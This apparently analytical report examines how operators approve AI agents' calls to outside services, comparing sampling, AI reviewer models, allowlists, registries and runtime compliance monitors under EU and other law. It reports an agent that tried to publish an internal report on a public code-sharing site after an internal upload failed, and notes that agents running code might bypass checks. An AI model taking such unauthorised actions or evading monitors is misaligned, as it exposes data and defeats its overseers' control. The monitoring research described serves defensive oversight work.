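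Sampling means letting some calls go ahead and checking a share of them afterwards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) accepts logging and later checks for low-risk navigation, but generally recommends a preview, confirmation or explicit approval before high-impact actions. Checking a random 10 per cent of the 200 calls, at 10 minutes each, would take just over three hours, but would miss any particular bad call nine times out of ten. If a service misused data in ten separate calls, the chance of checking at least one of them would be about 65 per cent ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), and the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

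Even a successful check comes too late to prevent the first disclosure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human involvement is not meaningful control if it begins after the consequential change. An operator can learn from sampling that its rules for harmless lookups are too loose, but an unlicensed export or a transfer without safeguards remains unlawful.

A second model can read every request, approve the safe ones and stop the rest or send them to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, such a model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6 per cent, and it did not get worse during long sessions. It also stopped an agent inside Anthropic from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after the agent had failed to upload it to an internal drive.

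Such a model still makes mistakes. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7 per cent of them even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or control. A company that has to explain a disclosure to a regulator needs to show more than that a model classified it as safe.

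A second model also can't ensure that the person correctly judges the requests it passes on. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model sorted the 18 actions and correctly sent all seven unwanted ones to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them.

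## How the three fixes compare and combine

An allowlist, a registry and a human reviewer cover different parts of approval, so an operator gains more by combining them than by choosing one. The table describes the best case for each, in which the allowlist's entries have been properly vetted, the registry checks companies and binds them to common terms, and the reviewer has the authority and time to decide.

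| | Allowlist | Registry | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Yes, before the task | Yes, if it checks legal entities and not just domains | Only if the reviewer can find out who runs the service |
| Assess | Yes, for the approved use | Partly | Partly |
| Bind | Yes | Yes, if the operator and the service have both accepted its terms | No |
| Record | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Monitor | Yes, if staff keep checking | Yes, if members keep checking | No |
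| Speed | Under a second | Under a second | Minutes, or weeks if legal work is missing |
| Share of tasks served | Tasks that need only listed services | More, because members pool their entries | Any task in principle, far fewer in practice |
| Cost | Each operator vets each service | Members share the vetting but pay fees | Staff time for each new request |
| Who is liable | The operator | The operator, with a possible claim against a member | The operator |

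A registry only partly assesses a service, because the member that admits a company cannot test how its service affects someone else's agent. The operator's record is also incomplete as long as the member holds the evidence, so the gateway should save a copy of the registry entry with each call.

Escalation serves fewer tasks than it first seems to, because a reviewer's approval cannot replace a missing contract, licence or assessment.

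Liability is nearly the same under all three fixes. A registry's terms may let the operator recover money from the member that admitted a bad company, but the operator still answers to the regulator. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that a contract can allocate tasks, liability and remedies, but cannot override the role that the facts give a company under the AI Act. An employer that becomes the provider of a modified recruitment agent stays the provider, even if the registry's terms assign it a different role.

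### Which fix satisfies which law

In this list, a fix fully satisfies a law if it can meet the duty to approve the counterparty once people have done the work it requires.

- Processor contracts under the GDPR: an allowlist can satisfy the rule fully. So can a registry, if its terms describe the work and the operator has examined how it vets companies. Escalation does not satisfy it at all.
- Transfers abroad under the GDPR: if an adequacy decision covers the transfer, all three can satisfy the rule fully once somebody has established where the data go. If the transfer depends on standard contractual clauses, an allowlist can satisfy it fully, a registry partly and escalation not at all. The registry can collect signatures, but each exporter still has to assess its own transfer.
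- Supplier rules in the AI Act: an allowlist can satisfy them fully if the agent's provider has tested the listed services and has agreements with the companies behind them. A registry can supply the agreement but not the test, so it satisfies them partly. Escalation does not satisfy them, although it can help with the separate duty of human oversight.
- DORA: an allowlist can satisfy it fully and a registry partly, since the bank must do its own due diligence. Escalation does not satisfy it for a call that counts as an ICT service. The proposed US guidance for banks would give more weight to shared checks.
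- Export licences: an allowlist can satisfy the rule fully if the entry refers to a licence that covers both the file and the recipient. A registry and a reviewer cannot replace a licence at all.
- Sanctions: no fix gives complete protection, because US liability is strict. An allowlist comes closest if software screens the company and its owners again before each call. A registry or a reviewer can help partly, by establishing whom to screen.

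The allowlist does best because it stores decisions that people have already made.

### A layered design

An operator can arrange the fixes in an order that starts by removing legal duties and ends with refusal:

1. The operator's rules state which data each kind of task needs, and the gateway removes any other personal data or controlled files from the call.
2. The gateway checks the allowlist. If an entry covers the service, the data and the purpose, the call goes ahead.
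3. If there is no entry, the gateway checks the registries that the operator trusts. The call goes ahead if the service meets the operator's conditions and every legal requirement for the call is in place.
4. Otherwise the gateway holds the call and asks a person.
5. If nobody with authority approves, or a legal requirement is still missing, the gateway refuses.

The data come first because many duties depend on what the call contains. A call stripped of personal data still passes through the other layers, since sanctions and DORA can apply to it, but it may qualify under an allowlist entry for a whole category of harmless lookups. The registry comes before a human reviewer because its members checked the service in advance, while a reviewer in the middle of a task often has only a web address.

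Suppose the recruitment agent in Paris wants to send a candidate's CV to the skills platform in Singapore.

At the data layer, the result depends on what the agent needs from the platform. If it only needs to know which skills a payroll manager usually has, the gateway removes the CV, sends the job title and records which fields it removed. No data protection duty then prevents the call. If the platform has to score the candidate's own experience, the CV stays in the call.

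The allowlist has no entry for the platform, so the gateway records the address and the failed lookup. The employer still lacks a processor contract, standard contractual clauses and a transfer assessment.

A trusted registry might list the platform. If both companies have signed its terms, including the standard clauses, the gateway records the version of the entry and the result of the revocation check. The contract is then in place, but the employer still needs an assessment covering this kind of transfer and must have told the candidate about transfers to Singapore. If its lawyers have already prepared the assessment and the notice, the CV can go without further delay.

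If something is missing, the gateway holds the CV and refers the case to a person. A recruiter can decide whether the task needs it, and a lawyer can complete the assessment. The gateway records what they saw and what they decided. If the platform has not signed the clauses, their approval does not replace the signature, so the gateway blocks the call and records the reason. The agent then continues without the platform.

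A duty under the AI Act may remain after the employer has met every data protection requirement. From December 2027, if the agent uses the platform's score to rank candidates, the agent's provider will need a supplier agreement and evidence that the rankings are still accurate and fair. The employer's gateway cannot produce either, so the employer should keep the score out of the ranking until the provider has both.

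The purchasing department can use these refusals to decide which company to vet next, such as a platform that agents requested forty times in a month.

### Keeping restricted data out of the call

The operator can also keep restricted data away from the agent, so that the agent has none to disclose. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for the digital and media industries, describes how the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 does this for its monthly payroll. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware. The agent receives only reference codes and the reasons an item needs attention. Before each run, the HR director specifies which records the agent may use and the maximum total payment. The protected system blocks and logs any action outside those limits.

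This works because the salary calculations take place inside the protected environment. But a skills platform that has to read a CV cannot work from a reference code. An operator can still reduce the data sent in the final call. The law firm Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* lists safeguards from the Spanish regulator's guidance, including filtering the data that pass between stages of an agent's reasoning and replacing users' identities with pseudonyms.

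According to an article in the National Law Review, the distinction between personal and non-personal data collapses when AI systems take in large amounts of context. That claim is too strong for a salary lookup with three fixed fields, but it fits a series of free-text questions. An agent might ask the same company about payroll managers in Basel, then about Portuguese speakers with a rare certificate, and then about career breaks in 2021. None of these questions includes the candidate's name, so a gateway that examines each call separately would let all three through, even though together they may identify one person.

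### What Singapore recommends for outside tools

Singapore launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The June 2026 version reflects feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

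IMDA advises organisations to list trusted MCP servers and let agents interact only with those. Contracts with the hosts of outside tools should state who is responsible for what, particularly security, performance and data protection. Organisations should also ask for limited-scope access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a host cannot provide these, IMDA suggests building an alternative in-house or keeping sensitive data away from the tool. Agents should be unable to act when their human supervisors are unreachable, or to take a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

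This advice supports most of the layered design. A strict reading of the list of trusted servers rules out any service found during a task, but some companies in the framework's case studies are more flexible. Tencent's coding assistant runs a trust check the first time a user connects a new MCP server. The drug company MSD is stricter with agents built into its suppliers' software, and by default confines each one to that supplier's own systems.

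Dayos, a software company, shows how an operator can limit how many requests reach a person. It scored each type of internal IT ticket by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60 per cent of tickets alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30 per cent and may not touch the other 10 per cent. These tickets mostly concern systems Dayos already knows, so an agent dealing with unknown counterparties could probably handle a smaller share alone.

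### Rules that take earlier steps into account

An automatic rule can judge a call by what the agent has already done as well as by what the call contains. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1]$$

$A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is the path of steps it has completed, and $s^*$ is the step it proposes next. $\Sigma$ holds facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break rule $j$. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

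A simple allowlist is a special case of a policy. It returns 0 for a permitted action and 1 for any other, regardless of the path. Instructions in the agent's prompt are not a policy in this sense, because they cannot stop a step.

One of the paper's example rules scores each attempt by the agent to send something outside the organisation. The score is the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, divided by the highest possible level. On a scale from 0 to 4, with a CV at 3, every external call after the agent has opened a CV scores 0.75. The rule would catch the three revealing questions about the candidate. It would also flag a harmless request for Swiss pay data, so an operator would want to exempt calls whose fixed fields cannot carry personal data.

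Another example rule requires human approval before a high-risk agent takes an external action. As written, the rule only checks for an approval somewhere in the path, so that approval would need the same limits as any other reused approval.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules into one score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If twenty rules each return 0.05, the combined score is about 0.64, so the gateway might stop a call that no single rule would have stopped. The formula also treats the rules as independent, although several may react to the same CV. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that organisations first run new rules without enforcing them and study which calls the rules would have affected.

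The software uses the score to decide whether to let the step through, pause it for a correction or a human decision, or block it and end the task. The organisation sets a limit on expected violations and tries to get as much useful work as possible within it. This suits internal policies, where a company may accept a small risk, but not licence requirements, because the law does not allow an exporter any unlicensed exports. A licence rule should return only 0 or 1, and a 1 should always block the call.

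The paper contains no experiments. Its reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with. The implementation treats the scores as signs of seriousness because nobody has yet checked them against real violations. The framework covers only one organisation's agents, so it could not follow a CV through the Singapore platform's own agents. An agent that can write and run code might bypass the checks unless the operator confines that code.

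### A test with four agents

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, tested rules of this kind for the GDPR. Their monitor, C-Trace, labels each message and tool call with the types of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves. It then applies four rules:

- The agent may use data for a purpose that needs consent only after the person has consented to that purpose.
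- Every purpose must be on a list that the operator has declared.
- A tool call may carry only the types of data that its purpose needs.
- After a person has asked for erasure, the agent may not disclose that person's data.

The four case studies were a shopping assistant, an airline's customer service agent, an agent with access to medical records and an agent that signs up bank customers. Each agent had 400 conversations designed to provoke a violation and 100 legitimate ones. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and had instructions not to refuse requests. Their behaviour without the monitor is therefore weak evidence of how current agents behave, but they committed plenty of violations for the monitor to catch.

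When the labels were correct, the monitor stopped every violation and raised no false alarms. Its own checks took a median of 1.8 millionths of a second per event. Microsoft's Presidio, which looks for personal data in individual messages, blocked many attempts to collect too much data but let through nearly all the violations of the consent rule. It had no record of what had happened earlier in the conversation.

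Labelling is the weak point. When Kahani and colleagues randomly removed 10 per cent of the data labels, up to 12 per cent of violations in a category got through. When they removed half the labels, up to 60 per cent did. In a separate test, adding wrong labels at a rate of 10 per cent caused false alarms in up to 16 per cent of legitimate conversations.

Missing data labels did not affect the purpose rule, because the operator had assigned a purpose to each tool beforehand. A service that the agent has just found has no assigned purpose, so the operator must either block it or assign it a purpose before the first call.

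In one example, a user tells the shopping agent that he consented to marketing yesterday. The monitor ignores the claim, because only the shop's own consent system can record consent. An operator could treat contracts in the same way, with a rule that Kahani and colleagues did not test:

$$\text{personal}(e_i) \wedge \text{processor}(e_i) = r \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, j < i : e_j = \text{Contract}(r)$$

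In words, if call $e_i$ sends personal data to processor $r$, the operator must already have recorded a contract with $r$. A real rule would also require the contract to be in force and to cover the work. A statement in the service's own Agent Card would not count.

### Which legal tests software can apply

Software can apply a legal test when the answer depends on recorded facts. It can check whether a contract is in force, whether a country has an adequacy decision, whether a licence names the recipient, and whether a company's name is on a sanctions list. It can also add up the shares of blocked owners if given reliable ownership data.

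Other tests require someone to judge whether a processor offers sufficient guarantees, whether a foreign surveillance law undermines a contract, whether a new test substantially modifies a recruitment agent, or whether a customer's explanation resolves a red flag. An AI system can prepare the analysis, but the operator must be able to defend the conclusion.

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) describes an attempt to have language models translate the GDPR into rules that software can apply. The models did well with conditions triggered by a particular event, but failed with absolute rights, narrow exceptions, violations by omission, and the difference between procedural and substantive requirements. Automatic translation is therefore poorly suited to the exceptions for transfers abroad, which are narrow, and to the duty to tell a job candidate about a recipient,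 which an employer violates by omission.

Even a rule that looks mechanical can involve interpretation. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge the violations in their test. The model agreed with their classification in 88 per cent of all cases, but only 71 per cent of those about consent.

Lawyers can turn some judgements into rules by making them in advance. They might decide that, for the next six months, the employer may send CVs to small software companies in Singapore that have signed the clauses and store the data there. The gateway then only has to check whether the platform meets those conditions. Lawyers must revise the decision if Singapore's law changes.

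### Proposals to change the law

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that policymakers need to change course soon. They write that the AI Act rests on the tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a distinct role. Digital Watch's *AI agents test limits of EU rules* reports that lawmakers are examining whether the AI Act and the GDPR cover agents adequately.

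Four changes would directly affect approval in advance. Only one, standard terms on first contact, appears to have a detailed proposal. The other three extend ideas from neighbouring fields.

A law could let an operator approve a category of recipients, such as providers of salary statistics in countries with adequate data protection, without naming each one. Biber and Ruhl's case for general permits supports this where the risk is low and the recipients are similar. The EU's general export authorisations already work this way, and US bank regulators propose to let banks leave many low-risk relationships out of their inventories. But services with the same description can differ greatly in quality and honesty, and a person whose data went to one of them would depend on the operator's log to find out which. Requiring the operator to record and report each recipient afterwards would partly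 address these problems, but it would not prevent the first disclosure.

**Standard terms on first contact.** *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a national registry that links every AI agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. When an agent meets a new counterparty, it would present machine-readable terms showing who is responsible for it and what it may do. Software would check each action against those terms and block any that violate them. This would address establishing identity and agreeing a contract, the steps that take longest when strangers deal with each other.

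The terms would still not show that the counterparty is competent or that its country's laws are acceptable. Suppliers might also refuse them. Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act cannot compel a tool provider chosen during a task to cooperate with the agent's provider, so lawmakers would have to add such a duty. Rida (2025) worries in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that delegation replaces a person's own choice with the agent's, reducing privacy and autonomy. Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on how many participants register, and in November 2026 they were still running simulations to measure it.

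A law could create a safe harbour from fines for operators that relied in good faith on a registry certified by a public authority. Operators would have a strong reason to join, and their fees could pay for better vetting than most could afford alone. EU trusted lists show that lawmakers can give a list legal force. The danger, shown by the failures of DigiNotar and TRUSTe, is that a protected operator has less reason to notice that the registry has stopped checking. Lawmakers could limit the protection to fines, so that injured people can still claim compensation, and end it as soon as the operator has a reason for doubt.

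Strict liability could replace prior approval. An operator would be free to use any service but would have to pay for all resulting harm, even if it had been careful. It would then have a reason to make whatever checks are worth their cost, without regulators having to prescribe them. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for those who deploy agents an open legal question. They warn that it could deter companies from using agents at all if there is no way to trace, manage and insure the risk. Liability may also extend beyond operators. In a securities filing they quote, Anthropic tells investors that it may face claims over its agents' actions even where a customer configured or supervised them.

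Strict liability also works only if the injured person discovers the harm, can trace it and can collect compensation. A candidate may never learn that a leaked CV cost her a job, and a small operator may go bankrupt before it pays. Compensation suits harms such as a wrong salary figure, because a company can correct the figure and estimate the loss. But no payment can retrieve a turbine blade design from a foreign weapons programme, so export licences would have to remain even if lawmakers relaxed other approvals.
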